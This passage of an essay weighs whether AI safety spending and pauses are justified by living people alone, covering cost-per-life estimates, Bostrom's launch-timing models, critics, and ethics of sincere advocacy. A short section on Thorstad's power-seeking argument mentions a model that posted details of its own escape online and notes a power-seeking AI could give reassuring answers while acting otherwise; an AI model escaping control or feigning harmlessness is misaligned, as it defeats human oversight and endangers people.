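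However, counting only beings who already exist undermines the case for these campaigns too. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and farmers usually apply reforms to the next flock. So a person who excludes future humans on principle can't easily include future hens, although someone who cares more about the near future can.

### Counting years as well as lives

The formula also overstates what present people gain from preventing later disasters. If AI kills everyone in 2090, many of the victims will have been born after 2026. Most of today's adults will already have died, and the rest will be old. Someone who counts only people alive now should therefore value reducing a risk less if the disaster would come later.

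A better measure is years of life saved. Gregory Lewis estimated this on the EA Forum in 2018, before most of the arguments about Alexander's label. He noted that 7.6 billion people were alive, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Very roughly, people would lose an average of 32.5 years each in an immediate extinction, or 247 billion years in total.

Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century, spread evenly, so that the chance in any one year was one in 10,000. He also assumed that spending $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of the risk. After allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, he found that $1 billion would save about 330,000 years of life, at an average cost of $9,200 a year of life and a range of $1,500 to $26,000. (Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000. The average is higher because it gives extra weight to the cases in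 which the money achieves little.)

That is much worse than bed nets, which cost $75 per year of life if saving a child costs $4,500 and the child lives another 60 years. But it compares well with what rich countries pay for additional healthcare, so Lewis thought reducing extinction risk was "still a good buy" for someone with a person-affecting view, though probably not the best one.

Lewis and Lifland reached such different results mainly because they made different assumptions about tractability. Lewis's project costs $100 billion over a century and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.99%, while Lifland's costs $3 billion and cuts it from 10% to 9.9%. Per percentage point, Lewis's project is over 300 times as expensive. Both men ignored future people, so the gap doesn't come from a difference in moral philosophy. One of Lewis's commenters had already made an estimate even more optimistic than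 Lifland's. He assumed a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion would reduce that chance by a hundredth, to 9.9%. This gave him a cost of $125 per life saved, and he preferred AI risk to poverty as a cause even for the sake of the present generation.

Lifland's advantage for AI also shrinks when we count years of life instead of lives. If his $375 saves an average person with 32.5 years left, each year of life costs about $12. That is six or seven times as cost-effective as bed nets, down from 12 times when counting lives, because the malaria charities mostly save small children, who have more years left. The advantage shrinks further if the danger is decades away.

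### Ten to a hundred times the present

A commenter under Lifland's post, apparently 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, suggested that a person would have to value future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present for existential risk to become the clear top priority.

Todd's main reason was diminishing returns. The first $1 billion might be very effective, but he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, and guessed that additional donations would then do 10 to 100 times less good. In a 2021 newsletter, he had calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities if it cost less than $234 billion. He thought $10 billion might buy the first percentage point, which would make it about 20 times as cost-effective as those charities, but the next might cost more than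 $100 billion and be less than twice as cost-effective. If returns fall that far, valuing future generations 10 to 100 times as much as the present would offset the decline.

This multiple is large, but tiny by longtermist standards. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate is about 10,000 future people for every person alive. Someone could give each of those future people a hundredth of the weight of a living person and still value the future 100 times as much as the present. Todd said only moderate weight on longtermism was necessary.

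Howie Lempel, who also worked at 80,000 Hours, had tweeted that he probably wouldn't be working on existential risk if he knew the world would end in 1,000 years. Since 1,000 years is more than ten generations, Lifland inferred that Lempel must think the risks are very hard to reduce. Lempel replied that people shouldn't read much into the tweet, because he had put little effort into it. He was more comfortable saying that he probably wouldn't do this work if the future held only about ten times as many beings as the present, or if future generations mattered only about ten times as much as the present one.

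Lempel was not especially pessimistic about tractability. He thought the best work on animals and global health was better than Lifland's table implied, and he found both causes more motivating than existential risk. His experience when he chose his career probably suited these causes better too. His remark was about what he would do, which he carefully distinguished from what he ought to do. So it is evidence about the motives of one person in AI safety's recruiting network, and only weak evidence about what the danger to living people can justify.

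### The test a government would use

Shulman and Thornley assessed a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They used the cost-benefit rules that American agencies already apply to matters like road safety, rather than a comparison with bed nets, which is not how governments usually judge spending. The package would cost less than $400 billion, mostly for pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance.

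They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and calculated the benefit as follows:

1. The package lowers the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. With under nine billion people alive, each American's chance of dying falls by at least five-ninths of that, or 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives on average.
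4. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive in 2025, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion, still more than the package costs. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the risk reduction, which makes the benefits over five times the costs. Also using a higher value of life and a lower discount rate raises the ratio to over 20.

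The estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and judge it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The claim is modest, but like the estimates in Lifland's table, it is a judgement about unprecedented events. Their case is stronger for pandemics, because they think the measures would pay for themselves just by making another Covid less likely.

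In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones considered AI alone. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so he reasons that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to Covid, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

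To allow for uncertainty, he ran his model 10 million times, each time drawing a risk from AI between 0% and 2% and varying how much of it spending could remove. When he counted only the present generation, the optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, with an average of 8.1%. When he also gave some weight to future people, as if they were one more generation the size of the present one, the average rose to 18.4%.

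Jones's model gets these results even though it assumes that spending reduces the risk only slightly. In his main example, spending 1% of American GDP for a year, about $280 billion, would remove around a third of 1% of the risk. In Lifland's calculation, $3 billion would remove 1%.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, got a similar result using the low risk estimate of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who doubts the danger. They put his estimate at about 1% and found that a planner acting for society would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. Their planner looks ahead indefinitely, though, so the result is not only about people now alive.

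### Why the tests disagree

Shulman and Thornley's package passes the government's cost-benefit test, but donors could save more lives per dollar by funding bed nets. Cutting the chance of a disaster that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected five million lives worldwide. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, about 18 times GiveWell's estimate for bed nets. The AI part, at $10 billion, might save many more lives per dollar than the rest. It would match bed nets if it alone produced a little under half of the total risk reduction.

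The two tests use different prices. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* points out that even the United Kingdom is willing to spend about $1 million to save a life. Combining each price with the number of people the payer counts gives these break-even points:

| Who pays, and for whom | Price of a life | Cut in extinction risk that $1 billion must buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A donor, for everyone alive | $4,500 | 0.003 percentage points |
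| The British government, for about 70 million residents | $1 million | 0.0014 percentage points |
| The American government, for 330 million residents | $7 million | 0.00004 percentage points |

The American government can accept a reduction in risk more than 60 times smaller than the donor can, even though it ignores 96% of the people whom extinction would kill. Its $7 million per life reflects what fairly rich people will pay for small improvements in their own safety. GiveWell's $4,500 is what it costs to save a child whom nobody has yet paid to protect, usually in a very poor country. The government uses its figure to judge whether a measure is worth more than it costs, while a donor uses GiveWell's to judge whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

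Lifland thought effective altruists should use the donor's test, because they claim to look for the best use of money anywhere in the world. On Twitter he added that advising individuals to build careers around existential risk might require some concern for future people. Matthew Yglesias, who wrote the Slow Boring article on longtermism, found the movement's emphasis on careers "a bit eccentric", but agreed that his own case for reducing these risks didn't extend to such career advice.

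An advocate who asks Congress to fund AI safety research can therefore base her case on benefits to living Americans, if she is roughly right about the risk and about what research can do. An advocate who tells a student that working on AI risk is the best use of a career needs to show a much larger reduction in risk, or else also count benefits to future generations. If she defends that advice by pointing out that governments would pay millions to save a life, she shows at most that the work is worth funding, when she needs to show that it does more good than the student's other options.

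### The sums in 2026

Lifland asked what another $100 million a year could do. The July 2026 *ai safety funder bulletin* lists expected donations of about $1.8 billion for 2026, up from roughly $550 million in 2025. The largest are $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. These figures are rough and include some double counting, and part of the money is for problems other than extinction, such as AI's effects on young people.

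The estimates of the risk are less up to date. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, found a median of 5% or 10% for existential risk from AI, depending on the question. Suppose donors keep giving $1.8 billion a year, either for five years because the danger is close, or for Lifland's 30. If the money again removes a hundredth of the risk, each life costs:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Five years, $9 billion | Thirty years, $54 billion |
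| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $1,125 | $6,750 |
| 5% | $2,250 | $13,500 |
| 1% | $11,250 | $67,500 |
| 0.1% | $112,500 | $675,000 |

AI safety still beats bed nets, but only if the danger is both high and close. The table may understate what AI safety spending achieves, because it assumes that spending 18 times as much money a year would achieve no more than Lifland's $100 million did. If the money removed a tenth of the risk, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large, and AI safety would easily beat bed nets at a risk of 5% or 10%. The break-even point does not depend on that assumption. To match bed nets, $9 billion must cut the risk by 0.025 percentage points, which is 1/200 of a 5% risk but a quarter of a 0.1% risk.

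These are averages, but a new donor needs to know how much good the next dollar will do. Lifland's best guess was that each doubling of spending achieves about as much as the last. On that assumption, a dollar does 18 times less good when the field spends $1.8 billion a year than when it spent $100 million. His estimate of $375 per life saved then becomes $6,750, a little more than it costs to save a life with bed nets. Shulman and Thornley give overlapping safeguards as one reason for such a decline. If two measures can each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second removes a quarter of a point.

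Money no longer seems to be the main shortage. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving write that they haven't received good applications to fill many important gaps, and that finding people to fill them takes far more staff time per dollar. This makes small donations less useful, but a talented recruit's work might be worth much more than her donations. The gaps also show that useful work remains, so returns may recover as the field grows.

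AI safety may receive much more money. In the forum post *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) warns of a possible "funding shock", citing an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential philanthropic spending of all kinds. If $10 billion a year of that went to AI safety, each year's donations would have to cut the risk by about 0.028 percentage points to match bed nets. As longtermists raise more money for AI, the next donation becomes harder to justify by present lives alone.

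### A sceptic's probabilities

All of these calculations take the danger from AI as given. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the leading reasons for believing in this danger are too weak.

Thorstad is responding to the argument that advanced AI systems will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful, but denies that this shows what an agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, he writes, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. To predict a catastrophe, advocates need to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

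Advocates often point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training, such as one that was supposed to open chests but learned to collect keys. Thorstad replies that these were mostly simple systems, and that modern language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

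That exchange is weak evidence about behaviour. A model can explain why something is wrong and do it anyway, as people do, and a system that sought power would have a reason to give the same answer. In 80,000 Hours' sandwich story, the model posted details of its escape online without being asked. Thorstad could fairly answer that this still falls far short of taking over the world, and that his aim was to show a gap in the argument. He doesn't offer his own probability.

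He concludes that doubts about the danger may make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive by comparison. The formula supports this conclusion, because the cost of each life saved would rise fiftyfold if his arguments persuaded someone to lower their estimate of the risk from 5% to 0.1%.

Present lives alone might not justify the priority under the government's test either. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1%, and the first dollar of spending brings benefits worth about three dollars. If the risk is 0.1%, the first dollar brings about 30 cents in benefits, and the optimal spending in the model is zero.

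## Whether present lives alone justify slowing AI

Money spent on safety research can't be spent on bed nets. A long pause in AI development may harm living people in a different way. If advanced AI would quickly lead to better medicine, some people would die waiting for it, and an advocate who counts only living people has to weigh those deaths against the ones the pause might prevent.

If only present lives count, a pause in AI development is harder to justify than a research budget, because a pause also delays AI's benefits to people alive now. A commenter raised this problem with Neel Nanda about three years after he had argued that even a 1% risk from AI was enough to support much of what effective altruists recommend. Suppose the risk is 2%, and pausing for ten years would halve it. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save 80 million lives on average. But about 68 million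 people would die each year, and if AI-enabled medicine could have saved them all, the pause would lead to about 680 million preventable deaths over the decade.

That last number is surely too high, since no technology would prevent every death from the day it arrived. But it would have to be more than eight times too high for the pause to save lives overall. Nanda replied that far fewer people were calling for a pause when he wrote his post. He thought the risk was well above 1%, so he was more sympathetic to a pause, even for the sake of living people. But he agreed that it was harder to persuade people to accept a pause, and that the case for one needed stronger arguments than he had given.

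### Risky surgery

In February 2026 Bostrom published a detailed analysis of this problem that counts only people who already exist, leaving out the future generations that dominated his 2003 argument for delay. He points out that living people are not safe without AI, since about 170,000 die every day and the rest will die within decades. Some writers compare building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

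He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years or so on average before an accident or something else killed them. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

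> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

If a successful launch left people with only 60 years to live, the condition would become (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67%. Even the lowest of these limits is far above the 1% or 10% that many advocates consider alarming.

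### How long to wait

Most people who want a pause would prefer a safer launch later to a dangerous one now, so Bostrom also models the timing. In his model, each year before the launch, one in 40 of the people now alive dies and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction.

Suppose the risk is 10%, and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 9%, which saves one person in 100 on average. But 2.5 people in 100 die during that year, so waiting costs more lives than it saves. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five percentage points and is worth the deaths. In general, living people do best if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

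> (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the launch should come when the risk is about 19%.

Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 99% risk now |
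| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Very fast safety research requires only a short delay. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying, so a long delay makes sense only when the risk is very high.

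Other assumptions can move the best launch date by decades. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year, most of those 1,400 years lose their value, and the best delay is 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. If people also value extra years less the more they already have, the best delay is a little over four years.

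Assuming that one in 40 people dies each year makes short delays look worse than they are. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people now alive will die decades from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the population rather than the assumed 2.5%. If the formula uses the actual death rate and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the launch should wait until the risk is about 6%, not 19%. So living people have more reason to accept a few years' delay than the table suggests. The correction matters less for a pause of several decades, because many of today's adults would die before it ended.

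### Fast development, then a short pause

In a later version of the model, the pace of safety research can vary over time. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after artificial general intelligence becomes possible but before anyone deploys it widely, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work.

In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away, and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% a year for another year, and then more slowly. The best pause after the system appears is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people could also shorten the five years of development, they would do best at either level of risk to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before deploying it.

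Bostrom proposes building the system quickly, then pausing to study it before deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on his assumption that safety research will advance rapidly once researchers can study the finished system. If they learn less from it than he expects, or if the system is dangerous before anyone deploys it, there is less reason to build it quickly.

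Someone would also have to pause AI development at the right moment. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading company uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably require cooperation between companies or government action. He lists many ways such a pause could go wrong. For example, pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause later, research might move to the military or to less careful countries, and a brief moratorium might become permanent.

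A critic on LessWrong replied that most of these problems show only that a pause might fail. The critic added that any realistic global pause would last until there was a consensus to end it. Even under Bostrom's assumptions, an advocate who cares only about living people could campaign now for the power to stop AI just before deployment.

### Häggström's criticism

In the comments on his paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct standpoint, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so it is worth finding out what it implies. The paper warns that its analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. When the commenter mentioned earlier predicted that people would quote the paper to promote speed in general, Bostrom answered that this was "plausible", and that the same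 was true of much of his other writing.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his own views of AI, but Bostrom's paper shocked him. In *Full speed ahead!*, he called its restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations, and he accused Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they leave for later. Bostrom had planned to analyse the timing of AI from the standpoint of humanity's survival too, but he set that aside and admitted he might never do it.

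It is hard to accuse Bostrom of hiding the restriction, since the paper's subtitle includes "existing people" and its abstract specifies the person-affecting standpoint. But some of his most quotable lines, including the comparison with surgery, don't repeat it. Häggström is less fair about the numbers. He writes that, under the model, an immediate launch is sometimes best at a 95% risk of doom, but this is true only if safety research makes no progress. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay is more than 15 years.

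Häggström also complains that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom had told another critic that the patient presumably gets the final decision about surgery, and that analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it. That answers the accusation that his calculation leaves no room for consent, but leaves open whether a company may go ahead without it. Someone can object to a company gambling with her life, even if the odds favour her, without appealing to the far future.

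### Who gets the extra years

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also mean the expected share of people who die. One reader noticed that this treats two very different events as equivalent: a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The reader expected almost everyone to find the second abhorrent. But anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the first is worse, because it would probably cause extinction.

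Bostrom replied that saying he considered a 97% risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He meant only that average life expectancy would rise under the simple model's assumptions. That model ignores how the extra years are distributed and whether each one is worth as much as the last, so he added more complicated versions. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers matched.

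The later versions do include the diminishing value of extra years. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining time or killed them on the spot. But the adjustment he takes from health economics is mild. It lowers the limit in the simple comparison only from 97% to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so long.

He also argues that giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. This assumes they would get the treatment. Another commenter doubted that everyone would live longer, and if only the rich did, the poor would share the risk without living longer themselves.

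### The length of the extra life

The best delay is short mainly because people are assumed to live much longer if AI succeeds. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months if success brings 1,400 years of life. If we put 60 years into the same formula, the delay becomes nearly 11 years.

If other kinds of medicine could extend life, people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom modelled the death rate falling, before the launch, to the level he expects superintelligence to achieve. In the scenario where general AI is five years away and the risk is 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. One commenter was frustrated that he said such a breakthrough could delay the launch considerably but never estimated how likely it was. He replied without giving a number.

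Other readers thought he had left out the worst outcomes, since the models have only two results, a long life or extinction. Powerful people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death.

### Wanting humanity to continue

The commenter who had predicted misuse of the paper also objected that living people want more than healthy years for themselves: they also want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children is a reason to wait, but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry. In the paper, he suggests the two might roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the separate analysis he had set aside.

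His second answer is less convincing. A woman's wish for humanity to continue after her death is a preference of an existing person, and she can have it without believing that we have duties to trillions of people who might be born.

The participants disagreed about how strong this preference is. One cited falling birth rates and a study in which people asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another was confident that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived out happy lives.

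One reader modified the timing model so that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations, and found that this modest preference greatly changed the results. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, living people who count only their own lifespans do best to launch AI in about nine years, when the risk is 32% and their life expectancy is 774 years. If they gave up a tenth of that, leaving almost 700 years, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to roughly 16%.

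Some people think the bigger problem is that advocates ignore the harm done by waiting. A commenter who welcomed the paper said it broke a major taboo on LessWrong by pointing out that a pause could gravely harm billions of living people. Another participant replied that many readers dread that AI will kill them and their families, and don't think of the danger mainly in terms of the far future. A third distinguished harming people from failing to help them, arguing that a government that slows medical progress has not given anyone cancer. The distinction may affect how much blame the government deserves, but it doesn't change whether the patients die.

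In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends faster AI development largely for the sake of people alive today. He expects it to bring them better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. He traces the opposing view to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. MacAskill had worried about this kind of argument in 2022.

### What a supporter of a long pause has to believe

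Suppose an advocate thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and wants to ban it permanently. If she wants to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today, she must expect successful superintelligence to add less than about four and a half years to the 40 they have left on average, since 40 ÷ 0.9 is about 44.4. Many people doubt that AI will cure ageing, and they can defend a ban on these grounds without mentioning future generations.

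If she does expect AI to cure ageing, she needs a further reason to support a ban. She might think companies have no right to take the risk without people's consent, or that the survivors would live under a dictator. She might want her grandchildren to have children of their own. Or she might think the vast number of possible future people outweighs everyone alive. Only the last is the hidden reason critics allege, and her support for a ban doesn't show which reason she holds.

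An opponent of pausing AI wrote on the EA Forum that many pause advocates had told them in private conversations that a pause could be justified even if billions of people died early for lack of better medicine. Whether that view depends on concern for future generations turns on how large a risk those advocates had in mind. If AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone, a pause that removed the danger would save 7.2 billion lives on average, so someone who cared only about living people could accept billions of early deaths. If the chance were 10%, the pause would save at most 800 million lives on average.

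Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this conflict because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill us. According to Bostrom, they want countries to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure supporting it, and research into better AI algorithms. At the 99.5% chance of doom that Arc attributes to Yudkowsky, launching superintelligence now would give living people an average of seven more years of life, compared with 40 if nobody launched it. Yudkowsky can therefore tell a television audience that AI will kill them and ask for a ban for that reason alone.

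He would need a further argument for how long the ban should last. In the table, the best delay for a 99% risk is about 16 years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. If research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. So even near-certain death supports a very long ban only if safety research is very slow. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no time limit, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help with the transition, so they apparently don't expect today's researchers to solve the problem soon.

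## Whether it is deceptive to give a reason that is not one's main reason

An advocate who wants AI banned for the sake of future generations could go on television and talk only about the danger to people alive today. Even if everything she said were true, she might be deceiving her audience, depending on what she was trying to make them believe. Philosophers disagree about how much of her own thinking she is obliged to tell them.

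An advocate who believes the danger is real can sincerely say "You should worry about AI because it may kill you", whatever her own motives are, because the claim is about AI and the listener. "I work on AI because it may kill my children" is a claim about her motives, and it is false if her children have little to do with why she does the work. Alexander's warning that AI "might kill you and everyone you know" and Zabel's "you and your loved ones might literally die" are both claims of the first kind.

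### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is telling someone something you believe to be false, intending her to believe it. Leaving something out isn't a lie, because a lie requires a statement. Deceiving is broader. You deceive someone if you intentionally cause her to believe something you know or believe to be false, and you can do this by staying silent or even by telling the truth.

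Philosophers call a true but misleading answer a palter. Suppose John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Valentino has been ill, but Mary went on a date with him last night. An advocate would be paltering if someone asked why she wanted AI banned and she truthfully answered "I have two small children" to make him think she had no interest in the far future.

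Usually nobody asks whether a stated reason is the main one. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, the philosopher James Mahon distinguishes two ways of not volunteering something. You are reticent if you leave out something that doesn't matter to the conversation, such as your salary when you chat to a stranger on a plane. You keep a secret if you leave out something that you think matters and that the other person doesn't know. Neither is deception unless you are trying to give the other person a false belief.

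Mahon sees nothing wrong with reticence in itself, but he thinks keeping a secret always needs a justification. This may be easy to find, as with a surprise party or a secret ballot. But if you keep a secret from someone without a justification, you withhold something you would want them to tell you if your positions were reversed, so you treat them as less deserving of the truth than you are.

By this test, whether an advocate's motives matter depends on what a viewer wants to know. If he wants to know how likely a disaster is, she should give him her evidence, and her hopes for the far future are irrelevant. Those hopes become relevant if he wants to know what her movement is ultimately trying to achieve.

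Philosophers also disagree about how much worse lying is than misleading people or withholding the truth. Mahon cites Jennifer Saul, who thinks misleading someone with the truth is as bad as lying to her, and Don Fallis, who thinks leaving her ignorant is "arguably on the same ethical footing" as deceiving her. Thomas Aquinas thought it lawful to hide the truth prudently by keeping it back. He might therefore excuse an advocate who says nothing false but wants her audience to stay ignorant of her aims, while Fallis might judge her as if she had deceived them.

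### The reasons citizens owe one another

Political philosophers have argued about a similar problem because laws bind people who disagree about religion and morality. John Rawls thought that citizens deciding fundamental political questions should give one another "public reasons", ones that everyone could reasonably accept. On his view, a Catholic shouldn't rest her case for an abortion law on the Pope's authority, but she can appeal to the value of human life.

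Rawls argues in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) that citizens must sincerely believe the reasons they offer are sufficient, but those reasons don't have to be the ones they care about most. He sees no conflict if a believer thinks her religious reasons for toleration are the true and deep ones and the political reasons are superficial. She may also talk about her religion in public, as long as sufficient public reasons follow in due course. Rawls thinks the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met this condition, however much they emphasised their faith, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values.

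If longtermism is like a religion in this respect, an advocate may leave it out of her argument when the danger to living people is enough to justify the law she wants. But the comparison fits only the more contentious parts of longtermism, such as the idea that we should care about adding trillions of happy people to the universe. Ordinary concern for later generations already looks like a public reason, since Rawls's examples of political values include securing the blessings of liberty for "ourselves and our posterity", and he assumes that a political society will continue indefinitely.

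Jonathan Quong proposes a stricter rule, which Zoffoli explains in *The role of public reason's principle of sincerity* using two citizens, Andy and Bea. Andy may support a law only if he reasonably believes that he and Bea are each justified in endorsing it and that she is justified in accepting the arguments he gives her. Suppose Andy is an atheist who offers Bea a biblical argument for a law he favours on other grounds. He thinks the argument is worthless, so by Quong's rule he is insincere. Robert Audi similarly asks why a reason should move other people if it doesn't move the person offering it.

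"Convergence" theorists such as Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier are more permissive. They hold that each citizen needs a conclusive reason to accept a law, but "they need not all have the same reason". On this view, Andy can sincerely tell Bea that her own reasonable beliefs give her a good reason to support the law. Quong replies that Andy may regard those beliefs as an illusion that justifies nothing. Zoffoli concludes that sincerity is desirable but not strictly required. He objects that Andy can't judge whether Bea is "justified" without some theory of what justifies a belief, and reasonable people disagree about those theories too.

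Most AI safety advocates are not in Andy's position. A longtermist also thinks it would be terrible if AI killed everyone alive, so when she warns people about it, she is giving a reason she accepts, even if another reason matters more to her.

The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman defends a duty of sincerity that would still let an advocate keep some things to herself. In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), he argues that judges should not knowingly make false or seriously misleading statements about their reasons. He treats candour as a more demanding standard, and thinks a judge who gives a sincere justification has done enough even if more candour would be better. He has extended the duty to other officials and to citizens, according to *Micah J. Schwartzman*, a profile of his work. One argument for the duty is that insincerity corrupts debate. If you refute a reason that an official doesn't rely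 on, she has no cause to change her mind, and you never get to examine the argument that convinced her.

Someone can also argue sincerely from premises she doesn't hold. Rawls calls this "conjecture" and says the speaker must be open about not asserting the premises herself. Schwartzman developed the idea and defended it against the charge of insincerity. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence fits this description well, because he argues openly from a standpoint he doesn't claim as his own. An advocate on television could do something similar by saying, "I also care about future generations, but you don't have to care about them to see that this is dangerous."

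All these rules are easier to follow when a person's public and private reasons support the same law. The political scientist Michael Neblo (2014), in *Motive Matters*, complains that Rawls's discussion of hypocrisy covers only such cases. Neblo's counterexample is a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people but defends his position with a respectable argument. Without the dislike, he would oppose it less strongly or not at all.

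Neblo thinks Rawls's theory needs a stricter test, in which a person sets their private doctrine aside, works out what they would support on public reasons alone, and then supports that. Suppose a longtermist wants to ban AI for 50 years, but public reasons alone would lead her to favour a five-year pause. Under this test she would have to campaign for the five-year pause, even if she told everyone about her longtermism. Neblo admits this is a lot to ask, because it makes people's deepest beliefs "either completely impotent or completely redundant" on the important questions of the day.

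### Doctrines that work better if few people hear them

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw that utilitarians might have a moral reason to be secretive. If an act is right when it has the best consequences, and people would do harm by misapplying that principle, then teaching it to them may be wrong. He accepted that a utilitarian might be right to recommend something privately that it would be wrong to advocate openly. Philosophers call a doctrine "esoteric" if, by its own standards, it should be kept from most people. On Sidgwick's argument, a misleading statement could be the right thing to say, though it would still be misleading.

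Jeff Sebo (2023) hypothesizes in *Esoteric Altruism* that effective altruism is partly esoteric, though he says he hasn't fully defended this. He suggests that doing the most good requires some indirect thinking, some discretion about what to tell others, and a tension between what people believe in theory and how they treat their own work and families. He thinks many projects are like this and doesn't find it particularly troubling, but he leaves open whether effective altruism is esoteric in a worse way.

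He discusses longtermism as an idea that may need careful handling even if it is correct, because someone could use it to rationalise definitely harming people now to possibly help far more beings in the future. He suggests that effective altruists could promote it only where they can also explain why it is important to respect rights and cultivate virtue, and he expects that they can do this while remaining honest.

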